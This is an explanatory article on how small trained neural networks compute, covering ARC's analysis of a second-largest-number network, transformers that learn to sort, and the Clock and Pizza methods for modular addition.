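Let M be the largest number so far, or 0 if every number so far has been negative. We can show by induction that n₂ + n₄ always equals M. At the start, both neurons and M are 0, so the claim holds. Suppose it holds before the network reads x. Then n₂ becomes M, and n₄ becomes ReLU(x − M), which is the amount by which x exceeds M, or 0 if it doesn't. The new sum is M + ReLU(x − M), which is the larger of M and x, so the claim still holds after x.

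Neuron 2 thus always holds the maximum of all the numbers before the latest one, and neuron 4 holds the amount by which the latest number raised that maximum. Together they carry out the textbook scan for the largest number, using the formula max(a, b) = b + ReLU(a − b).

### Maxima that leave one number out

Three more neurons build on these two:

n₇(next) = ReLU(n₂ + n₄ − x)

n₆(next) = ReLU(n₂ − x)

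n₁(next) = ReLU(n₂ + n₄ + n₆ − n₇ − x)

Neuron 7 computes ReLU(M − x), where M is the old maximum and x is the latest number. This equals max(M, x) − x, which is the new maximum minus the latest number.

Neuron 6 does the same but uses n₂ alone. At that moment n₂ is still the maximum of everything before the next-to-last number, so the next-to-last number doesn't affect the result. Neuron 6 therefore holds a leave-one-out maximum (the largest number in the list, ignoring the next-to-last one), again minus the latest number.

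Neuron 1 leaves out the number before that. Let y be the number the network read just before x. Then n₂ + n₄ is M, n₇ is M − y, and n₆ is the leave-one-out maximum minus y. The sum n₂ + n₄ + n₆ − n₇ equals the old leave-one-out maximum, because M and y cancel. Neuron 1 compares this maximum with x, so the number that neuron 6 left out is left out for one more step.

For the list 7, 3, 9, 5, the five neurons take these values:

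| Number just read | n₂ | n₄ | n₇ | n₆ | n₁ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0 | 7 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 7 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| 9 | 7 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 9 | 0 | 4 | 2 | 4 |

Adding the latest number, 5, to the last row's n₆ gives 7, which is the largest number when the 9 is ignored. Adding 5 to n₁ gives 9, the largest when the 3 is ignored.

The second-largest number in any list is the smallest of its leave-one-out maxima, which are the maxima found by ignoring each number in turn. Ignoring the largest number leaves the second-largest as the maximum, and ignoring any other number leaves the maximum unchanged. For 7, 3, 9, 5, the leave-one-out maxima are 9, 9, 7 and 9. The 7 is the second-largest number, and it comes third because the largest number is third in the list. This suits a network whose output layer can only add up neurons with fixed weights, because the neuron with the lower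 value indicates the position of the largest number.

However, leave-one-out maxima don't determine where the second-largest number is. The list 3, 7, 9, 5 has the same four maxima in the same order, but its second-largest number is in the second position instead of the first. A network that gives the right position for both lists needs more information in its hidden state than these maxima.

ARC extended the pattern to build a network by hand that computes all ten leave-one-out maxima and uses them to pick the right position 99% of the time. Its errors are about as common as lists with fewer than two positive numbers, which make up 1.1% of the test lists. A running maximum that starts at zero can't represent the second-largest number in those lists, which is negative or zero, though some of the errors may fall on other lists. The hand-built network has 22 neurons and the trained one has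 16, so the trained network can't simply be a noisy copy of it.

### Why ARC does not count the largest model as understood

The five neurons account for only part of the task. The largest of the ten numbers is equally likely to be in any position. If it is last, n₂ holds the second-largest number. If it is one or two places earlier, n₆ or n₁ lets the network recover the second-largest. In the other 70% of lists, all five neurons depend only on the largest and last numbers, so the network has to get the second-largest from the other 11 neurons. Most of those 11 have strong connections to many other neurons, and ARC has not matched them to neurons in the hand-built network.

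Rounding a weight that is only approximately 1 also introduces a small error at each step, and ARC's analysis doesn't track how these errors build up. They matter more for neurons like neuron 1, which combine several others. The rounded description doesn't predict that the network will be wrong on 4.7% of lists, and ARC considers an explanation incomplete until it gives a good estimate of the accuracy.

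The Alignment Research Center (ARC) has challenged other researchers to estimate this network's accuracy from its weights at least as well as random sampling does with the same amount of computation. ARC's *Competing with sampling* introduced the underlying conjecture, the matching sampling principle, which is that such a method always exists, given suitable advice about the network.

Sampling is hard to beat for a network this small. Testing 10,000 random lists takes about 29 million multiplications, or about 2,900 per list, and usually measures the accuracy to within about 0.2 percentage points. To meet the challenge, a method also has to work on average for copies of the network with noise added to the weights, so one lucky guess isn't enough. ARC says it would consider success a major research breakthrough.

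This is a much stricter standard than the interchange tests that most analysts use. Somebody could know which variables a network computes, and correctly predict the effect of changing them, without being able to calculate efficiently how often small errors will change the network's answer. Many researchers would say that person understands the algorithm. ARC wants estimates because it hopes to predict rare failures that sampling would miss, and the small errors are what matter for that purpose. ARC describes its approach as "ambitious" and "mechanistic" but says it may not be "interpretability".

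### Readers' analyses

After ARC released the models, readers on an online forum posted partial analyses of the 432-weight network. One reader found that, for neurons 1, 6, 7 and 8, a weighted sum of the largest and second-largest numbers so far accounted for about 99% of the variation in what each neuron receives from the others. The weights in the sum depended on how long ago the largest number had arrived. Leave-one-out maxima would produce this pattern, since each one equals the second-largest number when it leaves out the largest, and equals the largest otherwise. The reader had not worked out how the network tracks the position of the second-largest number.

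Martin Keane, another reader, studied how the network does this. Disabling almost any neuron sharply reduced accuracy, so the 11 neurons that ARC had not explained aren't redundant. When he replaced every number except the largest two with zero, the network was right every time, so its normal errors seem to come from interference by the other eight numbers.

Keane then described a position code in which the pattern of activity across the network's neurons moves along a spiral as the network reads more numbers. The output matrix converts the pattern's angle into scores for the ten positions. A second pattern, about a quarter of the size, separates lists in which the largest number comes first from lists in which the second-largest does. Without it, the network would have trouble telling those two positions apart.

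Keane also found that the set of active neurons is fairly stable once a large number has arrived. While the same neurons stay active, each step only multiplies the hidden state by a fixed matrix and adds the new input, so he could combine many steps into one matrix and analyse that. This could form the basis of a mechanistic estimate, but so far the analysis relies partly on patterns he observed by running the network, and ARC's standard requires deducing them from the weights. It is also informal forum work with much acknowledged hand-waving, so the spiral is best regarded as a promising hypothesis.

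### Progress on random networks

The Alignment Research Center's main advance since then concerns untrained networks. In May 2026, its paper *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* reported a way to estimate the average output of ordinary layered networks with random weights. The method starts with the bell-shaped distribution of the inputs and calculates approximately how each layer changes it, without running the network on any input. For networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons, it sometimes matched sampling's accuracy using less than a hundredth of the arithmetic.

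This doesn't carry over directly to *AlgZoo*. The method tracks only the simplest deviations from a bell curve, which is enough for a wide random network because its values stay close to that curve. Training can create important relationships that are more complicated, such as the exact cancellation in neuron 1. ARC suspects it could extend the method by supplying advice about which relationships to track and updating that advice at every training step.

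In June, Hilton, Christiano and Wu (2026) opened a contest with at least $100,000 in prizes for improving the method (*Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge*), but the contest also uses random networks. The same month, Mike Winer of the Alignment Research Center (ARC) described the work on finding structure and using it in estimates as half-baked in *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*. He wrote that ARC did not fully understand a single non-trivial problem of this type, and that continued failure on simple examples would be "a huge red flag".

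### How the textbook algorithms fare

Of the classical candidates, the running top-two scan comes closest to what ARC found in the 432-weight network. Any reliable one-pass network has to retain the two largest numbers and their positions, so some resemblance was to be expected. The scan's two values would also fit easily into this kind of network. If a is the largest number so far and b the second-largest, then after reading x the new second-largest is

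b + ReLU(x − b) − ReLU(x − a).

Neurons 2 and 4 already hold a and ReLU(x − a) in the right form. Two more neurons, built the same way, could hold b and ReLU(x − b), so four neurons would keep both values exactly, apart from the floor at zero.

ARC found the first pair of neurons but has not reported the second. The leave-one-out neurons compute something different from that second pair. At the end of the lists 7, 3, 9, 5 and 9, 3, 7, 5, the scan holds the same two values, 9 and 7. Neuron 6 ignores the third number, so its value is 2 on the first list and 4 on the second. An analyst who expected the scan would have correctly predicted the running maximum but been wrong about how the network finds the second-largest number.

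Nobody has reported a tournament or rank counting in any of these networks. The recurrent ones can't run a tournament because they process the numbers in one pass. Rank counting would require comparing each new number with every earlier one, and 16 neurons that also have to track positions have little capacity for that.

How the network handles positions may explain much of what remains unknown. A textbook algorithm simply keeps each number's position alongside its value, but the trained network has to encode both in the activity of the same 16 neurons. If Keane is right about the spiral, the network encodes positions using its least familiar method, which neither the scan nor the tournament would have led anyone to look for.

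## What do networks trained to sort compute?

Researchers have reverse-engineered several small transformers that learned to sort lists of whole numbers. Many of these networks write the sorted list one number at a time, from smallest to largest. After writing a number, they find the next larger number in the list and copy it. We call this the successor method.

### The successor method

Suppose that the input is 7, 3, 9, 5, followed by a separator symbol, and that the network has to continue with 3, 5, 7, 9. Like a language model, it predicts one symbol at a time, and everything it has written so far is part of the input for the next prediction. A single attention head can do the work:

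1. At the separator, the head gives most of its attention to the smallest number in the list, 3, and copies it to the output.
2. At the 3 it has just written, the head gives very little attention to numbers that are 3 or smaller. It gives most of its attention to the smallest of the others, 5, and copies that.
3. At the 5, it attends to the 7 and copies it, and at the 7 it does the same with the 9.

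The QK circuit selects the number and the OV circuit copies it. For this to work, the attention scores have to be low for every number up to the current one, jump just above it, and then fall as the numbers get larger. If the score falls by 1 for each step up, then after the network writes 3, the head gives about 87% of its attention to the 5, 12% to the 7 and 2% to the 9, so it mostly copies the 5.

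The closest textbook algorithm is selection sort, which finds the smallest number in the list, moves it to the front, and repeats with the numbers that remain. Unlike selection sort, the successor method doesn't have to keep track of which numbers remain, because the last number written marks how far it has got. Some of the resemblance comes from the task, since the output of any network that has to write the smallest number first will look like selection sort's.

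An attention head scores all the numbers in the list at the same time, so ranking sorting algorithms by their number of comparisons doesn't help predict which algorithm a network has learned. Selection sort would be near the bottom of that ranking because it makes as many comparisons as rank counting.

The successor method also differs from every comparison sort in where it gets the order of the numbers. These networks receive each number as a separate symbol, and before training the symbol for 5 is no closer to the symbol for 3 than to any other. The network has to learn from examples that 5 comes after 3, and it stores this in the QK matrix, which works like a table with a row for the number just written and a column for each number that might come next. The table works only for symbols that appeared in training, whereas a comparator can take any two numbers.

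### Sorting by quantiles

Qi and Zhong found the successor method and a quite different one in January 2023, in a project for a training camp. They trained transformers on three versions of the sorting task. Each transformer had one attention head, no ReLU neurons and about 15,000 weights.

| Network | Lists | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Writes the sorted list one number at a time | ten different numbers from 0 to 14 | right on all 3,003 possible sets of numbers |
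| Writes the sorted list one number at a time | ten numbers from 0 to 9, with repeats | right on 98.6% of random lists |
| Gives the whole sorted list at once | one to ten numbers from 0 to 9, with repeats | two errors found in a million extra tests |

The network trained to sort lists without repeated numbers used the successor method. Its attention went almost entirely to numbers larger than the last one written, and mostly to the smaller of these. In this simple form, the method can't handle repeats, because the correct number after a 3 may be another 3.

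The network that gives the whole list at once can't use the successor method at all, because it never sees its own earlier outputs. It has to work out directly which number belongs in each place. Let the list be a₀, a₁, … and let k be the place, counting from 0. Qi and Zhong found that the network scores each possible answer x by

Σ min(0, aᵢ − x) + (k + 0.5)·x,

where the sum runs over the whole list, and outputs the x with the highest score. The sum subtracts the distance from x down to every item below it, so it penalises large answers. The other term rewards large answers, and the reward grows with k.

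For the list (3, 10), some of the scores are:

| x | Sum | Score for k = 0 | Score for k = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| 3 | 0 | **1.5** | 4.5 |
| 6 | −3 | 0 | 6 |
| 10 | −7 | −2 | **8** |
| 11 | −9 | −3.5 | 7.5 |

The highest score is at 3 for the first place and at 10 for the second, as it should be.

The slope of the score explains why this works. When x goes up by one step, the second term adds k + 0.5, and the sum loses 1 for every item below x. Between items, the slope is therefore

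k + 0.5 − (number of items below x).

For k = 1 in the example, the slope is 1.5 below 3, 0.5 between 3 and 10, and −0.5 above 10. In general, the score rises while at most k items are below x and falls once more than k are, so it peaks at the item of rank k. This also holds when items repeat, because the count just jumps by more than one. Without the extra 0.5, the slope would be zero between two neighbouring items, and they would tie for the highest score.

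Statisticians use the same calculation to estimate quantiles, such as the median or the value that a quarter of the data falls below. To find the quantile for a fraction τ, they charge a guess x a penalty of τ for each unit that it falls short of an item and 1 − τ for each unit that it exceeds one, then choose the x with the smallest total. For n items, the total works out as a constant minus

Σ min(0, aᵢ − x) + τ·n·x.

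Minimising the penalty is therefore the same as maximising the network's score, with τ = (k + 0.5)/n. For (3, 10), the network's targets are the 25% and 75% quantiles.

The formula is standard in statistics but isn't a usual way to sort. However, it relies on the number of items below each possible value, which is also used in counting sort, a standard method for lists of small whole numbers. The network does something like the rank counting described earlier, but for every possible answer instead of every item in the list. An analyst who considered only comparison sorts would have missed this method.

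The weights match the formula closely. When Qi and Zhong calculated what each number adds to the output scores, they found two roughly straight lines meeting in a peak at that number, with the same slopes for all ten numbers. The head attends about equally to every number from 0 to 8, which adds up their contributions. The second term comes from a symbol that marks the beginning of the list and raises the scores of larger answers. The head's attention to this symbol grows almost linearly with k. Attention weights add to 1, so the head divides everything by the same total. This doesn't change which answer scores highest, so the method works for lists of different lengths.

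The network departs from the formula in two places. It attends less to 9s, which is harmless because min(0, 9 − x) is zero for every number the network can output. It also attends more to the smaller numbers in the list when finding the smallest one, so it seems to use a different method there.

### What the errors show

The failures that Qi and Zhong published fit the quantile method well. The network that outputs the whole list at once sorted one 0 and seven 9s as 0, 5, 9, 9, 9, 9, 9, 9. The 5 isn't in the input, so the network can't have copied it. Under the formula, the score for the second place should rise by only 0.5 per step from 0 to 9. The network's lines are only roughly straight, and a small bump could put the peak at 5.

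In its other known failure, the network sorted two 8s and eight 9s as one 8 and nine 9s. The slope between the two values is again only half a unit, but downwards. The slope is always this small at the first or last item of a run of equal numbers. Dividing by the total attention makes the differences even smaller on long lists.

The network that writes one number at a time made the same kinds of errors on lists with repeats, but much more often. For example, given five 1s and five 9s, it wrote five 1s, one 8 and four 9s. Given six 8s and four 9s, it wrote seven 8s and three 9s. It made these errors even though Qi and Zhong had added many lists with few distinct values to its training data.

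This result surprised them because the network had the easier task. Its lists always had ten numbers, and it could see the numbers it had already written. Qi and Zhong think the extra information led it to a worse algorithm. The successor method is easy to start learning, but when a list contains repeats, the network also has to count the items larger than the last number written and move on only when there are enough to fill the remaining places. A head that attends mostly to the next number is poorly suited to making that exact count.

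The weights suggest that the network learned a mixture of the quantile and successor methods. After small numbers, the head attended about equally to the whole list, as in the quantile method, but after large ones it partly favoured the next larger number, as in the successor method. The successor pattern appeared first during training, and the network later replaced only part of it.

Qi and Zhong also tested the explanation directly by making the head's queries the same whatever number the network had just written. The loss fell from 0.015 to about 0.0003, and the network sorted every test list correctly. This is good evidence that access to the previous number caused the problem, although they say they are not completely sure that the network was mixing the two methods.

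The two methods also produce different outputs after a mistake, so an analyst can tell them apart by inserting one. Suppose the input is 7, 3, 9, 5 and the analyst puts a 7 directly after the separator, where the 3 should be. The successor method then outputs 9, the next larger number in the input after 7. The quantile method outputs 5, because 5 belongs in the second position regardless of what came first.

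### How two heads share the work

A network with two heads can divide the successor method between them in several ways. Urdshals and Urdshals (2025), in *Structure Development in List-Sorting Transformers*, studied how this division develops during training. They followed Callum McDougall's October 2023 puzzle, *Mech Interp Challenge October Deciphering the Sorted List*, which asked readers to reverse-engineer a transformer with one layer and two attention heads. In their version, the transformer sorted lists of ten different numbers from 0 to 50.

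Within about a hundred training steps, the network had mostly learned to sort, and its two heads copied overlapping ranges of numbers. The overlap then gradually disappeared, until each head copied only its own separate blocks of numbers. Urdshals and Urdshals call this vocabulary-splitting.

The split network was simpler than the one before it, according to a measure based on how far the weights can move before the loss rises. Weight decay, a common training rule that keeps shrinking the weights, doesn't fully explain this simplification, because the heads also split the numbers when the researchers trained without it, though less cleanly.

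On other training data, one head copied the whole range of numbers, while the other attended to the same numbers but lowered their output scores. The second behavior is called copy suppression, and other researchers had already found it in the language model GPT-2.

One head in the sorting network suppresses the numbers that the other head copies. When Urdshals and Urdshals replaced the suppressing head's output with its average over the data, the network still sorted just as accurately, but its loss rose slightly and its predictions became less certain. The head therefore slightly increases the network's confidence in the right answer. In GPT-2, copy suppression seems to reduce overconfidence instead. The researchers suggest that it adjusts confidence to match accuracy in both networks, which would mean raising confidence in the sorting network because that network is almost never wrong.

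The gaps between neighbouring numbers in the sorted training lists largely determine which arrangement appears. In one set of experiments, the researchers kept the average gap close to 5 and changed how much the gaps varied:

| Allowed gaps | Variance of the gaps | Arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 11 | 6.8 | one head does nearly everything |
| 2 to 12 | 7.6 | copy suppression |
| 2 to 19 | 10.5 | copy suppression |
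| 2 to 21 | 10.8 | vocabulary-splitting |

Urdshals and Urdshals explain this by how much the network gains from a second head. When the gaps are very regular, one head is nearly enough, and weight decay shrinks the other almost to nothing. With slightly more varied gaps, the other head remains but is too weak to handle a range of its own, so it makes small corrections everywhere. With still more variation, the network benefits from having both heads at full strength.

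However, the mean and variance of the gaps can't be the whole explanation. Lists of ten numbers with a mean gap of 2.4 and a variance of 2.7 led to copy suppression, while lists of 21 numbers with the same mean and a variance of 2.9 led to vocabulary-splitting. The list length or the exact shape of the distribution probably matters too. The researchers also didn't systematically check how much the results depend on the random starting weights.

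The average gap between neighboring numbers in the sorted list affects the size of the blocks. Suppose the list contains 10, 12 and 15, and the network has just written 10. It must give clearly more attention to 12 than to 15. If the attention score falls steadily as the numbers rise, the difference between the two scores is three times the fall per step. Lists with smaller gaps need a steeper fall, and a head can make the fall steeper if each block covers fewer numbers. As this predicts, the blocks shrank as the gaps did. The average gap multiplied by the steepness stayed roughly constant while the gap varied about tenfold.

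In all three arrangements, the network finds the next larger number and copies it, so a more abstract description leaves out the differences between the heads.

### Where the table is unreliable

The successor method relies on a table in the QK matrix, and the table's accuracy depends on the training data. Large gaps are rare in random lists, so the network gets little training in jumping over them. In the standard network of Urdshals and Urdshals, the parts of the table for large jumps each covered less than half a percent of the training cases. The average loss there was between 0.3 and 0.6, compared with 0.02 to 0.04 in the parts the network used often. In one of the rare parts, attention on average rose with larger numbers instead of falling.

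Qi and Zhong saw the same weakness in their network for lists without repeats. With ten different numbers from 0 to 14, the largest possible gap is 6, and only nine of the 3,003 possible sets have a gap that large. When the next number was 6 larger than the last, the head gave it a lower score than the number the network had just written. The network still sorted all nine sets correctly, most likely because it had seen them all during training. Its highest loss was on a list made up of 0 and the numbers from 6 to 14.

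Tests on ordinary random lists would rarely reveal that a network uses the successor method. Analysts who suspect it does can test the network on lists with unusually large gaps between values, which would be no harder than usual for a comparison sort.

### A sorting program extracted from a network

People found the successor method by reading attention matrices, but a computer can also recover it. Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, rewrote trained transformers as programs and had an automatic procedure delete whatever wasn't needed to reproduce the networks' answers. For a transformer with one layer and one head that sorts different numbers, the result was a program of five lines. In words, they are:

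1. Score each earlier symbol by looking up the pair it forms with the current symbol in a table.
2. Convert the scores into attention weights, and record the total weight on each number.
3. Sharpen these totals so that only the largest stands out. If none stands out, choose the symbol that ends the list.
4. Use the result as the output scores.
5. Convert the output scores into probabilities.

Given 10, 15, 4, 9, the program writes 4, 9, 10, 15. It then stops because no number in the list is larger than 15, so the attention spreads out and the third line selects the end symbol. The first two lines implement the successor method, and the third compensates for attention that, on its own, is too spread out.

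The five-line description makes the program look slightly simpler and more faithful to the network than it is. The table in the first line covers 150 numbers, so it has more than 20,000 entries, and the procedure could not replace it with a simple rule. The procedure also could not match the third line to a standard operation, so Huang and colleagues inferred what that line does from sample inputs and outputs. The simplified program exactly matches the network's output on only about 90% of lists, which was their threshold for success.

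The finding seems repeatable. Huang and colleagues trained ten copies of the network from different random starting weights and extracted a program from each. The ten copies produced only two different programs, and the entries in their tables were very similar, with an average correlation of 0.96.

The network also worked on longer lists than it had trained on. It was right 97.8% of the time on inputs of up to 50 symbols, the lengths used in training, and right on every test list at lengths from 51 to 150. The longer lists were easier, probably because all the lists draw on the same 150 numbers, so longer lists have smaller gaps, and the table is most reliable for small gaps.

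*Transformers Learn Two Competing Sorting Algorithms, and Only One Length-Generalizes* (2026) reports that two-layer transformers learn two competing sorting algorithms, only one of which works at other lengths. The networks trained mostly on lists of 16 different numbers and had no direct information about each symbol's position. The paper calls omitting this information necessary for success on longer lists. That claim looks too strong, because the network that Huang and colleagues studied did receive positions. They started the training inputs at random positions so that the network had practice with every position.

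### Sorting by swapping neighbours

A network might learn something closer to a textbook sort if it had to rearrange the list step by step. In *Higher Embedding Dimension Creates a Stronger World Model*, Bhalla, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this with reinforcement learning, in which a network learns from rewards instead of correct answers. Small transformers received the numbers from 1 to 6, or from 1 to 8, in a random order. At each step they could only swap two neighbouring numbers. They got a reward of 1 for sorting the list and lost 0.001 for every swap that left it unsorted.

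Bubble sort uses the same swaps. It goes through the list from left to right and swaps any neighbours in the wrong order. In 2, 1, 6, 3, 5, 4, it would first swap the 2 and the 1. The trained networks instead mostly swapped the neighbours with the largest drop between them, which here are the 6 and the 3.

The reward does not favour either rule. Swapping two neighbours that are in the wrong order corrects exactly one pair of numbers, so any method that makes only such swaps takes the same number of steps. This list takes five steps, whichever pair is swapped first.

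Bhalla and colleagues trained 475 networks of different sizes and found that the attention scores at the last position tended to be higher for larger numbers, so the networks had learned the order of the symbols, as in the successor method. The networks then tended to choose the swap with the largest difference between neighbouring scores. In accurate networks, this rule predicted the chosen swap about 76% of the time for six numbers and 77% for eight. The chosen swap had one of the two largest differences more than 90% of the time.

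Many lists offer only one or two correct swaps, which makes these figures weaker evidence than they seem. With six numbers, if a network ordered them perfectly but picked at random among the correct swaps, the rule would still predict its choice about 45% of the time. The choice would be among the rule's top two candidates about 82% of the time, compared with 94% in the study. The networks do favour the largest drop, but the evidence for this is moderate.

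The rule also can't fully explain how these networks sort. Even in the larger networks trained on six numbers, the attention scores put only about 87% of pairs in the right order. Nearly all of those networks still chose a correct swap every time, so something else must correct the remaining mistakes. Bhalla and colleagues compared the rule with the networks' choices but did not test whether changing the attention scores changed those choices.

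Larger networks followed the rule more closely. For lists of six numbers, accuracy levelled off near 100% once each symbol's vector had about 6 dimensions, but the match with the rule kept improving until about 30 dimensions. Two networks can therefore sort about equally well even though the rule describes one much better than the other.

### Sorting networks as built-in parts

Some neural networks contain comparators, but only because people put them there. Petersen and colleagues built sorting networks into larger systems to help train those systems. In one of their experiments, a neural network assigns a score to each picture of a four-digit number. The training data contains the correct order of several pictures but not the numbers themselves. A sorting network sorts the scores, and training adjusts the scoring network to make the resulting order match the correct one.

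An ordinary comparator doesn't suit this use, because a small change in the scores usually leaves the order the same and so tells training nothing about which way to adjust them. Petersen and colleagues therefore used soft comparators that mix the two numbers. For inputs a and b, the smaller output is

α·a + (1 − α)·b, where α = 1 / (1 + e^(−s·(b − a))),

and the larger output uses the same two weights the other way round. With s = 1, the numbers 3 and 5 come out as about 3.24 and 4.76. A larger s brings the outputs closer to 3 and 5, but it also weakens the training signal for numbers that are far apart. Close numbers have the opposite problem, because the comparator blends them almost completely. The researchers reduced both problems by rescaling the differences before computing α, and they could then train with Batcher's bitonic network on up to 1,024 items.

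Training never changes how the comparators are arranged in these systems, so they provide no evidence that a neural network would learn a sorting network by itself. Hand-built examples don't provide such evidence either. These include the exact ReLU version of Batcher's network, which *On the algorithmic construction of deep ReLU networks* (2025) also constructs, and the small comparator network in *Arguments for the Unsuitability of Convolutional Neural Networks for Non-Local Tasks* (2021).

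No published study appears to have found a trained network that learned to sort with an arrangement of comparators. The experiments so far were unlikely to produce one. Batcher's network needs ten layers to sort 16 numbers, while most of the transformers described here have only one or two. They also work with a small set of known symbols, which makes a stored table practical. A fairer test would train a deep network to sort arbitrary real numbers and output the whole list at once. No table could cover every possible input, so the network would have to compute the order from the numbers themselves.

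## Do networks trained on arithmetic use the methods taught in school?

Children learn to add in columns, starting with the units and carrying into the next column. The networks that researchers have studied most can't do this because they receive each number as a single symbol, as in the sorting tasks, with no digits to arrange in columns. Their task is wrap-around addition modulo a number p, using the numbers from 0 to p − 1. Most people would work out 10 + 3 modulo 12 by adding to get 13 and then subtracting 12, but trained networks use a method based on circles.

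### Adding angles

In 2023, Neel Nanda and colleagues found the Clock method in a small transformer trained on addition modulo p. The transformer places the numbers evenly around a circle, with each number a at the angle w·a, where w = 2πk/p and the whole number k is the circle's frequency. With p = 12 and k = 1, neighbouring numbers are 30° apart, as on a clock face.

The Clock can add two angles without handling the angles themselves, because the standard trigonometric identities need only the coordinates of the two points:

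cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)·cos(wb) − sin(wa)·sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa)·cos(wb) + cos(wa)·sin(wb)

For 10 + 3 modulo 12, the number 10 is at 300°, with coordinates (0.5, −0.87), and 3 is at 90°, with coordinates (0, 1). The first identity gives 0.5·0 + 0.87·1 = 0.87 and the second gives −0.87·0 + 0.5·1 = 0.5. The point (0.87, 0.5) is at 30°, which is the position of 1.

The network then compares this point with the position of each possible answer c. It multiplies matching coordinates and adds the results, giving c the score cos(w(a + b − c)), which reaches its maximum of 1 only when c is the right answer.

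One circle is unreliable when p is large. With p = 59 and k = 1, the right answer scores 1 and its neighbours score 0.994, so a little noise could give a neighbour the highest score. Networks therefore add the scores from several circles with different frequencies. With frequencies 3, 17 and 44, for example, the right answer scores 3 and an answer that is one too high scores only 0.69.

The Clock has to multiply the coordinates of a by those of b, and layers of ReLU neurons can only approximate multiplication. Nanda and colleagues attributed the multiplication to attention. An attention head multiplies the information it copies by an attention weight, and both can depend on the input.

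### Averaging points

Zhong and colleagues asked what happens without this source of multiplication. They trained transformers with p = 59 in which the attention weights were fixed and equal, so the attention layer could only average the two points. The average is the midpoint between them, and another identity gives its coordinates:

cos(w(a − b)/2) · ( cos(w(a + b)/2), sin(w(a + b)/2) ).

The part in the large brackets is a direction at half the angle of the sum. The factor in front only determines how far the midpoint lies from the centre along that direction, and on which side. The midpoints of all pairs with the same answer therefore lie on one line through the centre, and the network has to recognise that line. The region closest to each line looks like two opposite slices of a pizza, hence the name.

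Modulo 12, 10 + 3 and 5 + 8 both equal 1. The midpoint for 10 + 3 is (0.25, 0.07), at an angle of 15°. The midpoint for 5 + 8 is (−0.68, −0.18), at 195°, on the same line through the center. Doubling the angles gives 30° and 390°, which are both the position of 1 on the circle.

Doubling an angle takes only absolute values, which ReLU neurons can compute exactly, since |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). For a midpoint (x, y), the two numbers

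|x| − |y| and (|x + y| − |x − y|)/√2

are approximately the coordinates of a point at twice the angle. For 10 + 3 they are 0.18 and 0.09, which puts the point at 27°. The nearest number on the clock face is 1, at 30°.

The trained networks used a more complicated version of this step with more neurons. Zhong and colleagues ran these neurons on every input and confirmed that they double the angle, but did not explain how. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) describes the layer as performing numerical integration. Its many neurons respond to different directions, and their weighted sum approximates an integral over all directions, much as thin rectangles approximate the area under a curve.

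The Pizza method fails when two numbers are on opposite sides of the circle. On a clock face, the midpoints for 1 + 7 and 2 + 8 are both at the centre, although the answers are 8 and 10. When p is odd, no two numbers are exactly opposite, but nearly opposite pairs have midpoints so close to the centre that noise can hide their direction. Using several circles with different frequencies helps, because a pair that is opposite on one circle usually isn't on another. When Zhong and colleagues kept only one circle in a trained network, its accuracy fell to 32.8%, compared with 91.4% when they kept three. The network also had three weaker circles, which placed pairs that were nearly opposite on the main circles close together, and with all six it was always right.

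### How Zhong and colleagues told them apart

Averaging and multiplying both give correct answers, so Zhong and colleagues looked for other consequences of each method. They compared a network with fixed attention to one with ordinary attention.

One test slightly changes the vector for a, then the vector for b, and measures the effect on an answer's score. If the network uses only the average, the same change to either vector has exactly the same effect. If it multiplies, the effect of changing a depends on b. In the clock-face example, the change to a that most increases the right answer's score points at 300°, and the corresponding change to b points at 90°. The similarity of the two directions, on a scale where 1 means identical, averaged 0.99 in the network with fixed attention and 0.33 in the other.

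Another test uses the distance between a and b. In the Pizza method, the right answer's score is |cos(w(a − b)/2)|, so pairs that are further apart on the circle get lower scores. On the clock face, the right answer scores 0.97 for 0 + 1 and 0.26 for 10 + 3, although both sums equal 1. The Clock method gives both pairs a score of 1. Zhong and colleagues measured how much the right answer's score varies among pairs with the same difference, as a share of its variation over all pairs. This share was 0.17 in the network with fixed attention, where distance explained most of the variation, and 0.85 in the network with ordinary attention.

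Keeping a single circle made the contrast clearer. The fixed-attention network's accuracy dropped to zero at particular distances, as the Pizza algorithm predicts, while the other network's accuracy did not depend on distance. The Pizza formula also accounted for about 99% of the variation in the fixed-attention network's scores, compared with 75% for the Clock formula.

Next, the researchers trained many networks with attention between these two extremes. As they made attention less uniform, the measurements shifted fairly sharply from the Pizza's values to the Clock's, and wider networks shifted later. But this comparison included only networks whose number vectors formed clean circles, which made up 34% of the one-layer networks and 6% to 12% of the deeper ones. In some of the others, the vectors formed lines or looping three-dimensional curves, which Zhong and colleagues left for later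 work. Waves of different frequencies trace looping curves when plotted against each other, so some of these networks may have used the same kind of waves without arranging them in clean circles.

### The approximate Chinese remainder account

McCracken and colleagues argued in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) that the Clock and the Pizza are versions of a single procedure. They compared it to the Chinese remainder theorem, a result about splitting a calculation into smaller ones.

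To add 10 and 3 modulo 12, for instance, you can work with remainders modulo 3 and modulo 4. The remainders of 10 are 1 and 2, and those of 3 are 0 and 3. Adding them separately gives 1 modulo 3 and 5 modulo 4, which wraps around to 1. The only number from 0 to 11 that leaves remainder 1 in both cases is 1, so that is the answer. The method works because 3 and 4 multiply to 12 and have no common factor greater than 1.

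Circles can do the same calculation. With p = 12, a circle of frequency 4 puts 0, 3, 6 and 9 at the same point, so a number's position depends only on its remainder modulo 3. A circle of frequency 3 gives the remainder modulo 4. Adding the scores from the two circles gives the right answer 2 and every other number at most 1. A set of numbers with the same remainder, such as 1, 4, 7 and 10, is called a coset.

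A prime such as 59 has no smaller factors, so the theorem can't be used to split the problem. McCracken and colleagues argue that networks still do something similar, using approximate cosets. They illustrate the idea with a frequency of 11. Modulo 66, positions on this circle repeat every 6 numbers, so a neuron that responds most strongly to 0 responds just as strongly to 6, 12, 18 and so on. Modulo 67, no two of the 67 numbers share a position, but each step of 6 moves only about 5° around the circle. The neuron therefore still responds to 6 and 12, but more weakly with each step. In their account, each neuron picks out an approximate coset that contains the answer, and the output layer adds up this evidence over several frequencies.

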